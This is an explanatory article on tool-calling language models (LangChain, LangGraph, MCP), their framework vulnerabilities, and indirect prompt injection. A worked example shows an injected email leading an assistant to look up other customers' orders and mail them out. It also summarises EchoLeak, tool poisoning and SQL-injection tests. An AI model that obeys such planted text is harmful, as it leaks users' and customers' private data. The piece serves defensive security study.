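# Language models that call tools and APIs: the attack surface and the monitoring of their actions

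## What happens when a language model calls a tool?

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it can write an email or a database query, but it can't send the email or run the query. Developers make these actions possible with *tool calls*. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names a function and gives its arguments, and other software reads that text and runs the function. Some vendors call this function calling. Tool calls let models look up orders, search the web, edit files and run commands on a computer. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step.

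Tool calls change the consequences of a model's mistakes. As Granados points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), a model without tools can only suggest steps, such as opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email, and the user then has to carry them out one by one. Granados treats this as wasted effort, which it mostly is, but a person who carries out each step can also refuse one that looks wrong. When software executes the model's output directly, the user loses that chance unless a developer builds it back in. Security researchers therefore study how harmful calls come about, and developers build monitors that examine calls and allow, block or report them. Both kinds of work depend on how a single call works.

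### One call, step by step

Suppose an online shop's support staff use an assistant that runs on a language model. The shop's developers have given it three tools. `read_mail` fetches messages from the support inbox. `query_orders` looks up any order in the shop's database, one at a time. `send_mail` sends a message with any text from the shop's address to any recipient. A staff member asks the assistant to answer the customer who wants to know where order 4417 is.

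The application sends that request to the model together with a definition of each tool. A definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the function accepts. For `query_orders` it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "query_orders",
  "description": "Look up one order by number. Returns items, status and address.",
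  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide says that these definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. They count against the model's context limit, and OpenAI bills for them as input. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives only a tool's schema and the results it returns, never its code. The model therefore can't check the code to find out whether a tool's description is outdated or dishonest.

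The model now produces its output. It can answer in words, or it can emit one or more calls. The order number is already in the request, so the first call may well be this:

```json
{
  "name": "query_orders",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "4417" }
}
```

Each vendor formats the call slightly differently and adds an identifier so that the application can match the result to the call. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." If the application discarded these four lines, the database would receive nothing.

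The application parses the model's text, finds the function it names and runs it with the arguments given. The function logs in to the order database with a *credential* (a password or key) that the developers issued for this purpose. The model doesn't need to see the credential. LangChain, described in the next part, lets developers pass API keys to tools as run data, separate from the message history. This is sensible, but it doesn't limit what the model can use the key to do. The database receives a valid query from a valid account, and nothing in the query shows whether the model wrote it because of a staff member's request or a stray sentence in somebody's email.

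How much control the model has over a function depends on how many arguments the developers let it fill in. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the application already knows. In its example, a refund function takes no parameters, and the application's code supplies the order number. OpenAI gives this advice to make calls more reliable, but it also improves security, because nobody can persuade a model to change an argument that it does not write. The shop's developers could have fixed the recipient of `send_mail` to the customer named on the order. They left it open, as developers often do when they want the assistant to be able to write to the courier too.

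The application then sends a second request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result, all of which the model reads before producing its next output. In the shop's case, the model might call `read_mail` to find the customer's question, then call `send_mail` with the reply, then tell the staff member that the reply has been sent. Anthropic describes this pattern as a while loop in which the application runs the tool and sends back the result as long as the model's response ends in a tool call. One response can also contain several calls, although the sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* limits the model to one per turn.

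Errors reach the model by the same route. When a call fails, for example because a date has the wrong format, the application normally passes the error message back so that the model can correct the argument and try again. This makes agents more robust, but it also means that they rarely stop after one failed call.

By the third or fourth round, the staff member's request, the order record and the customer's email all sit in one stretch of text. In 2023, NVIDIA's security testers wrote in *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* that a prompt holds both control and data, and that models at the time offered no way to separate them. A conventional program can mark the customer's email as data and never execute it, but a language model reads the email the same way it reads its instructions. This makes *indirect prompt injection* possible, in which an attacker plants instructions in content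 that a model reads during its work.

Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, in a loop on its own servers, and the developer's application usually sees those calls only after they have finished. In that case, a check in the shop's own code could record a call but not stop it.

### What LangChain and LangGraph supply

A competent programmer can write this loop in an afternoon, but many use a *framework*, a software library that connects a model to tools, data and memory, such as the widely known LangChain. When NVIDIA's testers examined LangChain in 2023, its typical building block was the *chain*, a fixed sequence of steps that puts the user's input into a template, sends it to the model, turns the reply into a call to an outside service and tidies up the answer. In an agent, by contrast, the model's output determines which step comes next and how many steps there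 are.

LangChain's documentation now centres on agents, and defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete". The *harness* is everything around the loop, such as the prompt, the tools and any extra code that shapes the model's behaviour. A developer passes a model, a list of tools and a system prompt to the function `create_agent`. The tools can be ordinary Python functions. If the list is empty, LangChain notes in *Agents*, the result is a model that cannot call any tools, so the shop's assistant would go back to being a chatbot.

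`create_agent` uses LangGraph, a companion library that represents an agent as a graph. The nodes are steps, and the edges determine which step can follow which. According to LangChain's *create_agent* reference page, one node calls the model. If the reply contains tool calls, a second node executes them and appends the results to the list of messages, and the first node calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool calls. Developers can insert their own code, called *middleware*, before and after these steps. Middleware can hide a tool from the model, remove personal data from a result, or hold a call until a person approves it.

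The framework also keeps *state*, which is the conversation history plus any fields the developer adds. The application can use a component that LangChain calls a checkpointer to store that state under a thread identifier and resume the conversation later. This lets support staff pick up a complaint where they left it. It also keeps whatever the model has read available for longer, so a customer's email that entered the history on Monday can still be in the model's input on Thursday.

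Unless the developer sets another limit, an agent built with LangChain's `create_agent` that keeps calling tools stops only after 9,999 steps. LangChain recommends a lower limit for production use. An assistant with `send_mail` could email many customers before reaching the default limit.

### How MCP differs

LangChain's simplest tools are functions inside the developer's own application. The *Model Context Protocol*, or MCP, lets an application use tools that run in somebody else's program. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The release post for the 28 July 2026 version reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds repeatedly download the same package, so the figure doesn't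 measure the number of users, but it does suggest that MCP is now in common use.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the protocol's three roles. The *host* is the application that people use, here the support assistant. It manages the connection to the model and holds the conversation. A *server* is a program that offers tools; the shop's mail provider might run one that offers `read_mail` and `send_mail`. A *client* is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. The client sends the message `tools/list`, and the server returns the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, which the host gives to the model. When the model emits a call, the client sends `tools/call` with the same name and arguments as in the JSON above. The server runs the function and returns the result.

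A server can be local or remote. The client launches a local server as a process on the same machine and exchanges lines of text with it. It sends each message to a remote server as a web request to a single address. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives the messages the same meaning in both cases, but the risks differ because the shop runs an outside party's code on its own computer when the server is local and sends its data to an outside party's computer when the server is remote.

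LangChain and MCP are complementary. LangChain runs the loop, and MCP standardizes how an application discovers and uses what another program offers. A LangChain agent can load tools from an MCP server while it runs. This affects security because it changes who writes the tool definitions. The shop's developers wrote the definition of `query_orders` themselves, but an MCP server's operator writes the definitions of its tools and may change the list of tools over time. Hiding hostile instructions in a tool's name, description or schema is called *tool poisoning*. The model reads those instructions before it calls any tool.

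The specification tries to limit this by keeping the full conversation history with the host. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This separates the servers from each other, but their results all still enter the model's context, where text from one server can influence a call to another. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. It also states that a human should always be able to deny a call, but "should" in such documents means a strong recommendation, not a requirement. The same page leaves the form of user interaction open. The host's developers therefore decide whether anyone looks at a call before it runs.

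The July version also removed sessions, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records. A server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. On servers that don't require a login, anyone with the identifier can use the basket. Because the identifier appears in the model's text, developers can see it, but it can also leak.

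### What the assistant exposes

A system's *attack surface* is the set of all points where someone can influence it or extract something from it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *LLM agents security duality*, that tool use enlarges this set for language models.

| | No tools | `read_mail`, `query_orders`, `send_mail` |
|---|---|---|
| Who can put text before the model | The developers and the staff member, including anything the staff member pastes in | Also anyone who writes to the support address, anyone who can fill in a field of an order, and the authors of the tool definitions |
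| What the model's output can disclose | Its instructions and the current conversation | Also the support inbox and every order the database account can read |
| What the output can do | Appear on a staff member's screen | Query the database and send mail in the shop's name |
| Credentials in play | None for outside systems | One for the mailbox, one for the database |
| Code that can contain a flaw | The chat application | Also the framework, the tools and any MCP servers |

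The tools pose more risk together than separately. With `query_orders` alone, the assistant can show a customer's address to a staff member who could have looked it up anyway. If the assistant also has `read_mail`, a stranger's message can influence which order the model looks up, but the answer still goes only to the staff member. With `send_mail` as well, a stranger's message can lead the model to look up another customer's data and send it outside the company. A developer who reviews each tool separately could approve all three without noticing this risk.

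Harm can start from three places. Outsiders can plant text where the model will read it, for instance just by emailing a support inbox. Suppliers can write a misleading or hostile tool, or supply a sound one and alter it later. The model can also make a bad choice without an attack. If asked to clear a backlog of complaints, it might promise forty customers a refund that no one at the shop had approved. Xu and colleagues divide the threats differently, into flaws inside the agent, attacks from outside, and failures that arise as the agent interacts with tools and other agents. Separating outsiders from suppliers helps in tracing a harmful call, because their text enters the loop at different steps. A supplier's tool description arrives with the first request, while an outsider's email arrives later, as the result of a call that the staff member wanted. A filter on incoming mail would not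 catch a dishonest tool description, and neither a mail filter nor an honest supplier would stop the model from promising unapproved refunds.

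## What security holes has the framework code itself added?

The shop's `query_orders` tool accepts one order number, and the shop's developers wrote the database query that uses it. Many framework components instead let the model write a whole query, which they send to the database, or a whole program, which they run. The components' developers often treated the model as part of their own application and checked its output no more than their own code. But a model's output depends on everything in its input, so anyone who can add text to that input may be able to write the query or program.

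Since 2023, LangChain, LangGraph and similar libraries have repeatedly had the same fault. They run the model's text as code, send it to a database as a query, or rebuild it into one of their own internal objects. Each published flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register, and most have a severity score from 0 to 10, where 9 or above is critical.

### The LangChain flaws of 2023

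LangChain shipped a chain called `llm_math` that let users ask mathematical questions in ordinary words. The chain had the model write Python code for the problem, then ran it in a Python interpreter. NVIDIA's testers found that a user could get the model to write code unrelated to mathematics, which the chain would also run. This flaw, CVE-2023-29374, allowed *remote code execution*, which means an outsider could run programs on somebody else's server. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10.

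The testers found the same weakness in two other chains. One read a web service's documentation and let the model write the request to send. An attacker could redirect that request to a different address (CVE-2023-32786). This attack, called *server-side request forgery*, can reach internal systems that accept requests only from the company's own server. The other chain turned questions into SQL, the language most databases use, and ran whatever query the model wrote (CVE-2023-32785). In an ordinary *SQL injection*, an attacker's input becomes part of a database command because a programmer forgot to separate the two. In this chain they could not be separated, because the model wrote the entire command.

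LangChain first heard of the maths flaw on 30 January 2023, and version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit that NVIDIA's testers had found. The other two chains still appeared exploitable in version 0.0.193 when NVIDIA published its findings. NVIDIA stressed that the chains seemed to be examples of what LangChain could do, and that LangChain's core was not at fault. By the time of publication, LangChain had removed the chains from the core library, although developers could still import them from older versions.

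The pattern remained after the removal. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* examines a Python tool in LangChain's separate experimental package that executes all but the last line of the model's code and then evaluates the last line. A function with "sanitize" in its name processes the code first, but it only strips spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the code. The tool is meant to run code, so it is a less clear-cut security hole than a calculator that runs arbitrary programs. Still, a developer who saw the function's name could easily assume that it made the code safe.

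### Two attempts to measure the problem

NVIDIA's three chains came from one library. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) searched for remote code execution flaws across frameworks. *LLM4Shell* (Liu and Li, 2024), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, explained the method. The researchers listed the functions that can execute code and mapped which functions in a framework call which others. They then looked for call chains, which are paths from a function that an application would use to one that can execute code. At the time of the talk, they had examined eight frameworks and found 44 such chains, 37 of which could trigger code execution.

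So the problem was not unique to LangChain. But the 37 are paths through library code, and an application is at risk only if it uses one of the affected functions and lets an outsider's text into the prompt.

Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, instead closely tested one application they had built, a small job-posting website with a chatbot that ran on LangChain 0.0.189 and GPT-3.5. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement, so the only restrictions were those in the model's prompt. They tested two LangChain components: an *SQL chain*, which runs one query per question, and an *SQL agent*, which can run several. They repeated each attack 30 times.

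| Condition | What the attack did | Success, SQL chain | Success, SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's default prompt | Deleted a table | 100% | 100% |
| LangChain's default prompt | Changed another person's record | 100% | 100% |
| LangChain's default prompt | Copied out a table of users | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt forbids changes to the data | Deleted a table | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt forbids reading other users' data | Read another user's data | 100% | 100% |
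| Attacker's text sits in a job posting | Falsified the answer to another user | 100% | 60% |
| Attacker's text sits in a job posting | Changed another user's email address | Not possible | 100% |

The first three rows hardly describe attacks, since the chatbot was designed to do what anyone asked. The next two matter more, because the added restrictions stopped the simplest attempts but failed every time against better-worded ones. Pedro and colleagues knew of no way to write a prompt whose restrictions would provably hold against every input.

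The last two rows show indirect prompt injection. The attacker never used the chatbot. Another user asked an innocent question about job postings, the query returned the attacker's text, and the model followed it. Changing the victim's email address lets the attacker take over the account. Only the agent could make this change, because it required an extra query in the middle of answering the question. The agent's flexibility made the worst outcome possible, even though it made falsifying the answer less reliable.

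The researchers tested seven models in total. The two attacks on prompt restrictions worked on every model reliable enough to run the chatbot. The email attack failed on GPT-4. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2 it changed the address but left visible traces in the answer. All these models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would comply. The design of the test application is more relevant today, because a database account with permission to delete tables is dangerous with any model that can sometimes be prompted to delete one.

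Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences: narrowing the account's permissions, rewriting queries before they run, having a second model check them, and loading the needed data into the prompt in advance so the model has less reason to query. They reported that these worked in one realistic application with an acceptable loss of speed, and called the results preliminary. Narrower permissions work no matter what the model writes.

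*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) still includes this route among the classic web attacks that an outsider can carry out through a model. The attacker is an ordinary website visitor who has no direct access to the site's database but reaches it through the chatbot's connection.

### How a dictionary became a secret: CVE-2025-68664

The most serious recent flaw in LangChain was in `langchain-core`, which the rest of the library depends on, so developers couldn't avoid it by leaving out a risky chain. The flaw didn't involve a query or a program.

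A framework has to save its objects, such as messages and prompt templates, and rebuild them later. LangChain converts each object into a *dictionary*, a set of named values, and adds a reserved key, `lc`, to mark it as a LangChain object. When the loading functions `load()` and `loads()` find that key, they rebuild the object. Ordinary data can also include a dictionary with an `lc` key, so the saving functions have to *escape* that dictionary, or wrap it so that the loader treats it as plain data.

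The saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, stored an outsider's dictionary with an `lc` key unchanged, so LangChain revived it as a genuine object when loading it. One type of object, called a "secret", contained only the name of an environment variable, which is a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Developers commonly keep API keys in these variables. By default, the loader looked up the variable named in a secret and inserted its value.

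The attacker still had to get the value out. The simplest way is through an application that returns the revived data, for example as part of a message history. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, found another way that needs no reply from the model. LangChain allowed the loader to create an object that sends a web request as soon as it is created, and that request could carry a secret to an outside address. Cyata also raised the possibility of code execution through the Jinja2 template format, but only if the application later rendered the revived template. It found no way to trigger this by loading alone.

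Few applications accept a saved object directly, but attackers have an easier route through the model's reply. The reply reaches LangChain with additional fields, named `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, and a prompt injection can influence what they contain. Several of LangChain's own features, including an older version of its event streaming, saved and reloaded this data internally, so an application could be vulnerable even if its developer never called `load()`. LangChain's advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV republished as *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), calls these fields the most common attack vector. Nobody has published a count of attacks to support that, so "most likely" may be the safer reading.

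A customer's email to the shop could thus, in principle, lead to the theft of the key the application uses to pay for the model. The leak would happen inside LangChain as it processed the assistant's reply. The assistant would not have to call `send_mail` or any other tool after reading the email, so a monitor that examines only tool calls would not detect the leak.

LangChain published the advisory in December 2025 together with the fix, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of `langchain-core`. The saving functions now escape dictionaries that contain `lc`. By default, the loader also now revives only classes from the core library, doesn't read environment variables, and blocks Jinja2 templates. The escaping alone would have fixed the bug, but the loader changes limit the damage if somebody finds a way around the escaping. Cyata's researcher also reported a closely related flaw in LangChain's JavaScript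 version, CVE-2025-68665.

The official record, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), carries GitHub's severity score of 9.3 (critical). The ratings in *CVE-2025-68664*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), work out to 8.2 (high). GitHub and NVD agree on how easy the attack is and how much it reveals, but disagree on whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable software. GitHub says it does, which seems closer to what would happen in practice, because a thief would use a stolen API key against some other system.

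### The flaws of 2026

LangChain's repair was incomplete. In May 2026, LangChain disclosed CVE-2026-44843, which has a score of 8.2 (OSV, *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724*, 2026). Some older parts of the library still set the loader to accept every class on LangChain's list, despite the new default. A separate gap in the check for secrets left some dictionaries unescaped. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix both problems.

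The first of these problems affects fewer applications than the December flaw did, because an application is vulnerable only if it accepts structured data from outside, passes it to LangChain without forcing it into a fixed format, and uses one of the older functions. An attacker could then insert invented messages into a stored conversation, including messages that appear to come from the model or the developer. The model would reread them in every later exchange.

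Tokarev (2026), in *LangDrained*, a report by the data-security company Cyera, described a *path traversal* flaw in how LangChain loads prompt templates (CVE-2026-34070, scored 7.5). A template can name a separate file of examples, and LangChain opened that file without checking where it was. On a service where users share templates, an attacker could name a configuration file on the server and read its contents. LangChain would open only JSON, YAML and plain-text files, but Tokarev points out that those formats often hold cloud credentials. Version 1.2.22 of `langchain-core` fixes the flaw. The report's closing upgrade advice mentions only earlier versions, so a reader who followed it exactly could stay exposed.

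LangGraph's flaws are in its checkpointers, which store an application's state. The SQLite version lets an application search stored states by labels such as a user's name. The code kept the values in a search separate from the SQL command but inserted the label names directly into the command, so anyone who could choose a label name could add their own SQL (CVE-2025-67644, scored 7.3). In Tokarev's example, a company lets employees look up their own chats with an HR assistant, and the flaw would let one employee read everyone's chats.

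Porat (2026), writing for the security company Check Point in *From SQLi to RCE*, showed that an attacker can go further and use the injected SQL to make the database return a fake stored state. Before the fix, LangGraph unpacked that state with code that would import any Python module the data named and call a function from it. This second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, combined with the SQL injection to let the attacker run commands on the server. The Hacker News (2026) lists its severity score as only 6.8. Neither flaw's score reaches the critical range, so a team that patched strictly in order of score could leave both for later, despite the danger of the combination.

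According to Porat, the attack chain threatens only teams that host LangGraph themselves, use the SQLite checkpointer and let users control the search filter. A similar flaw in the Redis checkpointer, CVE-2026-27022, has the same conditions. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and is not vulnerable. LangChain fixed the SQLite injection in December 2025, three weeks after Check Point's report, which broke the attack chain. It did not fix the unpacking code until March 2026. Porat lists that second fix under `langgraph` 1.0.10 in one place and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 in another, so it is sensible to update both.

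None of these researchers reports an attack on a real LangChain or LangGraph user. On 24 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a working demonstration of the December flaw existed, but it did not record active exploitation. This is at most mildly reassuring, because a stolen environment variable leaves little trace and attackers do target this kind of software. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in Langflow, a different tool with a similar name, within 20 hours of its disclosure.

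### Are these just ordinary software bugs?

Tokarev finds it striking that the three flaws Cyera reported belong to long-known classes and that finding them required no understanding of how language models work. If the same is true of framework flaws in general, developers need the same security practices that other web software needs, and little else.

One way to test this is to ask whether an attack would still work if the model were removed.

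| Flaw | What the software trusts | Fix | Does the attack need the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | Python code from the model | LangChain 0.0.141 | Yes |
| CVE-2023-32786 | A web request from the model | Chain removed from the core library | Yes |
| CVE-2023-32785 | A database query from the model | Chain removed from the core library | Yes |
| CVE-2025-68664 | A dictionary with the `lc` key | `langchain-core` 0.3.81, 1.2.5 | No, but the model is the likeliest route |
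| CVE-2026-44843 | Structured data from a request | `langchain-core` 0.3.85, 1.3.3 | No |
| CVE-2026-34070 | A file path in a template | `langchain-core` 1.2.22 | No |
| CVE-2025-67644 | A label name in a search | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 | No |
| CVE-2026-27022 | A label name in a search | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 | No |
| CVE-2026-28277 | A stored state | `langgraph` 1.0.10, `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 | No |

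By this test, Tokarev is right about most of the recent flaws. The template loader and the checkpointers would be just as broken in a program with no model. CVE-2025-68664 fits his description less well, and he himself calls prompt injection the most practical way to exploit it. The missing escape is an ordinary mistake, but an outsider reaches it in an unusual way. A careful web developer reduces every incoming message to plain text, which would normally keep out a hostile dictionary. Here the model creates the dictionary after that check, when it turns the plain text into structured data.

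*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test on a much larger scale. Five researchers reviewed by hand 2,888 published flaws in 230 open-source components used in AI software. Only 41 required a language model somewhere in the attack. Another 75 were conventional flaws in software built around language models, and the rest did not involve such models. These counts strongly support the ordinary-bug view. The researchers left out cases with too little evidence, so the figure of 41 may be slightly low, but hardly by enough to change that conclusion.

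But the 41 flaws are more severe on average. Of these, 21 (51.2%) were critical, a larger share than in any of the groups that Ma and colleagues compared them with. The numbers are too small to give the exact percentage much weight, but a high share is to be expected given how these flaws work. In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written, and in seven more it ran a query from the model. Another seven involved the model's choice of tools or arguments. The rest arose when software displayed or parsed the model's output unsafely. Such flaws also occur outside LangChain. In the framework Langroid, an agent could be led to produce a data expression that the software then evaluated as code (CVE-2025-46725).

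These flaws also seem harder to repair. Ma and colleagues gave their collection to 20 combinations of coding agents and models. In 16 of them, the agent fixed none of the flaws in at least one category, and many patches either left the hole open or broke the feature. A missing escape has an obvious fix that doesn't affect users, but a tool meant to run whatever code the model writes has no such fix, so its developers can only restrict what that code can reach.

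### What LangChain leaves to developers

LangChain's advisories leave developers responsible for several precautions. According to OSV's copy of the May 2026 advisory, developers should use `load()` and `loads()` only on saved objects from a trusted source, and never as a general way to read web requests, tool inputs or chat messages. They should also list which classes the loader may recreate. The advisory deprecates the older functions, so applications that use them have to move to newer ones. OSV's copy of the December advisory says developers may turn Jinja2 templates back on only if they trust the data. Developers can follow this advice only if they know which data is trustworthy, and the December flaw was dangerous because LangChain's own saved output looked trustworthy when it wasn't.

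NVIDIA's 2023 recommendation does not require that judgement. Its testers advised developers to assume that anyone whose text enters the prompt controls the model's output, and to check that output before other software interprets it. They also recommended that each later call run with the lowest level of access held by anyone who had contributed to the prompt. Under that rule, once a customer's email is in the conversation, the shop's assistant could look up only the orders that customer is allowed to see, even though the staff member asking may see them all.

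## How can text that a model reads make it act against its user?

An outsider can misuse the shop's assistant even if LangChain, the tools and the database contain no bugs to fix. In an indirect prompt injection, the outsider sends an email, the model reads it, and the model emits a valid call that no one at the shop wanted.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The model reads the staff member's request and the customer's email in one sequence. The application marks where each message begins, and vendors train their models to give the developer's and the user's messages more weight than a tool result. But the marks are part of the same text, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong part. Xu and colleagues use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the failure in which a model treats material that it should only process as an instruction to follow.

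The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term *prompt injection*, naming it after SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use it for *jailbreaking*, in which a user talks a model into saying something its vendor forbids. A developer who confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor that does not affect the developer's own business. The victim of prompt injection is the user, or anyone whose data the user can reach.

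Prompt injection is harder to repair than SQL injection, which a programmer can prevent by sending the command and the outsider's values to the database separately. A prompt doesn't allow this separation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that checking the input against a schema doesn't help either. The schema of `send_mail` requires the recipient to be a string, so an attacker's address passes the check.

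The developers also can't tell the model to ignore every request in an email, because customers write to the shop to request things. "Please send it to my new address" is a normal message if the person who placed the order wrote it and an attempted theft if anyone else did, and the text alone doesn't show whether the writer is entitled to ask.

### From `read_mail` to `send_mail`

Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to answer the unread mail. The model emits a `read_mail` call, and the result contains twelve messages, eleven of them ordinary. The twelfth looks like a complaint about a late parcel, but it also contains a request for the assistant to collect details of other orders and send them to an outside address.

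The application adds all twelve messages to the conversation and calls the model again. The model answers some of the customers. Then, if the injection works, it emits a `query_orders` call for order 4416, which is unrelated to any of the emails. Because the order number is well formed, the application logs in with the shop's credential and returns a stranger's name, address and purchases. The model then requests orders 4415 and 4414. Since the tool returns one order at a time, the number of orders stolen depends on how long the loop runs. Finally, the model emits a `send_mail` call to send the collected records to the attacker's address, and the mail server delivers the message.

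The staff member may see only the assistant's final message, in which it reports, almost accurately, that it has answered the unread mail. Each call on its own could also be part of the assistant's normal work. To find evidence of the attack, a reviewer has to compare the calls with each other and with the request, because nobody asked about order 4416 and the last recipient isn't a customer.

The same malicious email might fail in one run and succeed in another, because a model's output varies. Willison therefore doubts that a warning in the prompt, like the restrictions that failed in Pedro and colleagues' tests, will always work.

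### The confused deputy

Computer security has long called part of this problem the "confused deputy". In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

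Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permissions because the customer ran it, and the operators' permission for the protected directory. It had no way to specify to the operating system which of the two to use for a particular file. The compiler was a *confused deputy*, a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves.

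The shop's assistant fits this description well. The writer of the twelfth email can't query the order database, but the assistant can. The database accepts the assistant's credential because it is valid, just as the operating system accepted the compiler's permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised. Hardy had poor results when he tried to solve the problem with stricter lists of forbidden actions. Each new rule about which files a program could open either created another hole or broke legitimate programs, and the last version he wrote down needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

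The analogy breaks down because an outsider can control much more of what a model does. Tymshare's customer could supply only a file name, which the compiler put in the place its programmers had reserved for it before it went on compiling. An injected email can give a model a different job, with new tools to call and new arguments to fill in. The user's role also differs. At Tymshare, the person who ran the deputy misused it, while the staff member who runs the shop's assistant is honest and may never learn about the twelfth email.

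Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, recommends the same idea for agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

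The shop's application could restrict `send_mail` to replying to the current message, so that the model could not send stolen records to anyone other than the sender. But if the attacker wrote that message, the reply would go to the attacker and could still contain another customer's order. The developers would also have to restrict `query_orders` to the sender's own orders, which is close to what NVIDIA's testers recommended in 2023. With both restrictions, a redirected model could do little damage in this shop.

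A general office assistant is harder to confine because its developers can't foresee which files and recipients each request will need. Someone has to decide which capabilities to grant for each task, and if the model decides after reading the email, the attacker can influence the choice. Hardy's compiler had separate lines of code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model makes the same `send_mail` call whether the recipient came from the staff member or from the email, so telling the two apart requires taint tracking, in which software follows data from its origin.

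### From demonstration to product

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that reach a model through text it retrieves. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They argued that once an application feeds retrieved text to a model, processing that text resembles running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, code-completion tools, and test applications they had built.

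Their list of possible harms is based on what attackers usually want, and includes stealing data, defrauding the user, breaking into connected systems, distorting a summary and making the assistant useless. They also described an assistant like the shop's, which reads and sends mail and has access to personal data. Such an assistant could leak data and could forward the hostile message to new victims, spreading the text like a computer worm. The attacker might not have to plan each step, since a model can work out how to reach a goal that the injected text merely states.

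Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that these attacks were possible on systems from early 2023, but didn't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, is the best-documented case in a widely used product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and produce an answer that leaked internal data outside the company. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so the researchers called the attack *zero-click*. It got past several safeguards, including Microsoft's filter for detecting injected instructions.

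According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it publicly on 11 June. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) as command injection, a broad class that includes attacks that insert an extra command into a conventional program. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives its severity scores as 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD. Microsoft reported no known attack on a customer.

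Willison lists fourteen reports from before EchoLeak of the same kind of data theft by prompt injection, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. The oldest is from April 2023. Like EchoLeak, these were mostly findings that the vendor then fixed. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but whether it was first depends on what counts as such a use. EchoLeak differs from the earlier reports in that the victim did nothing beyond using Copilot normally.

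Copilot had no tool for sending email on its own, but the employee's software sent the data out in a web request that it made automatically while displaying the answer. A developer who reads only the list of tools can therefore miss a way for data to leak. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. In that case the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or their employer's logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and nobody has tied it to a real victim either.

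### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison reduces these cases to three ingredients, which he calls the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, fetch private data and send it out. The third ingredient includes any tool that makes a web request and any answer that contains an image or a link.

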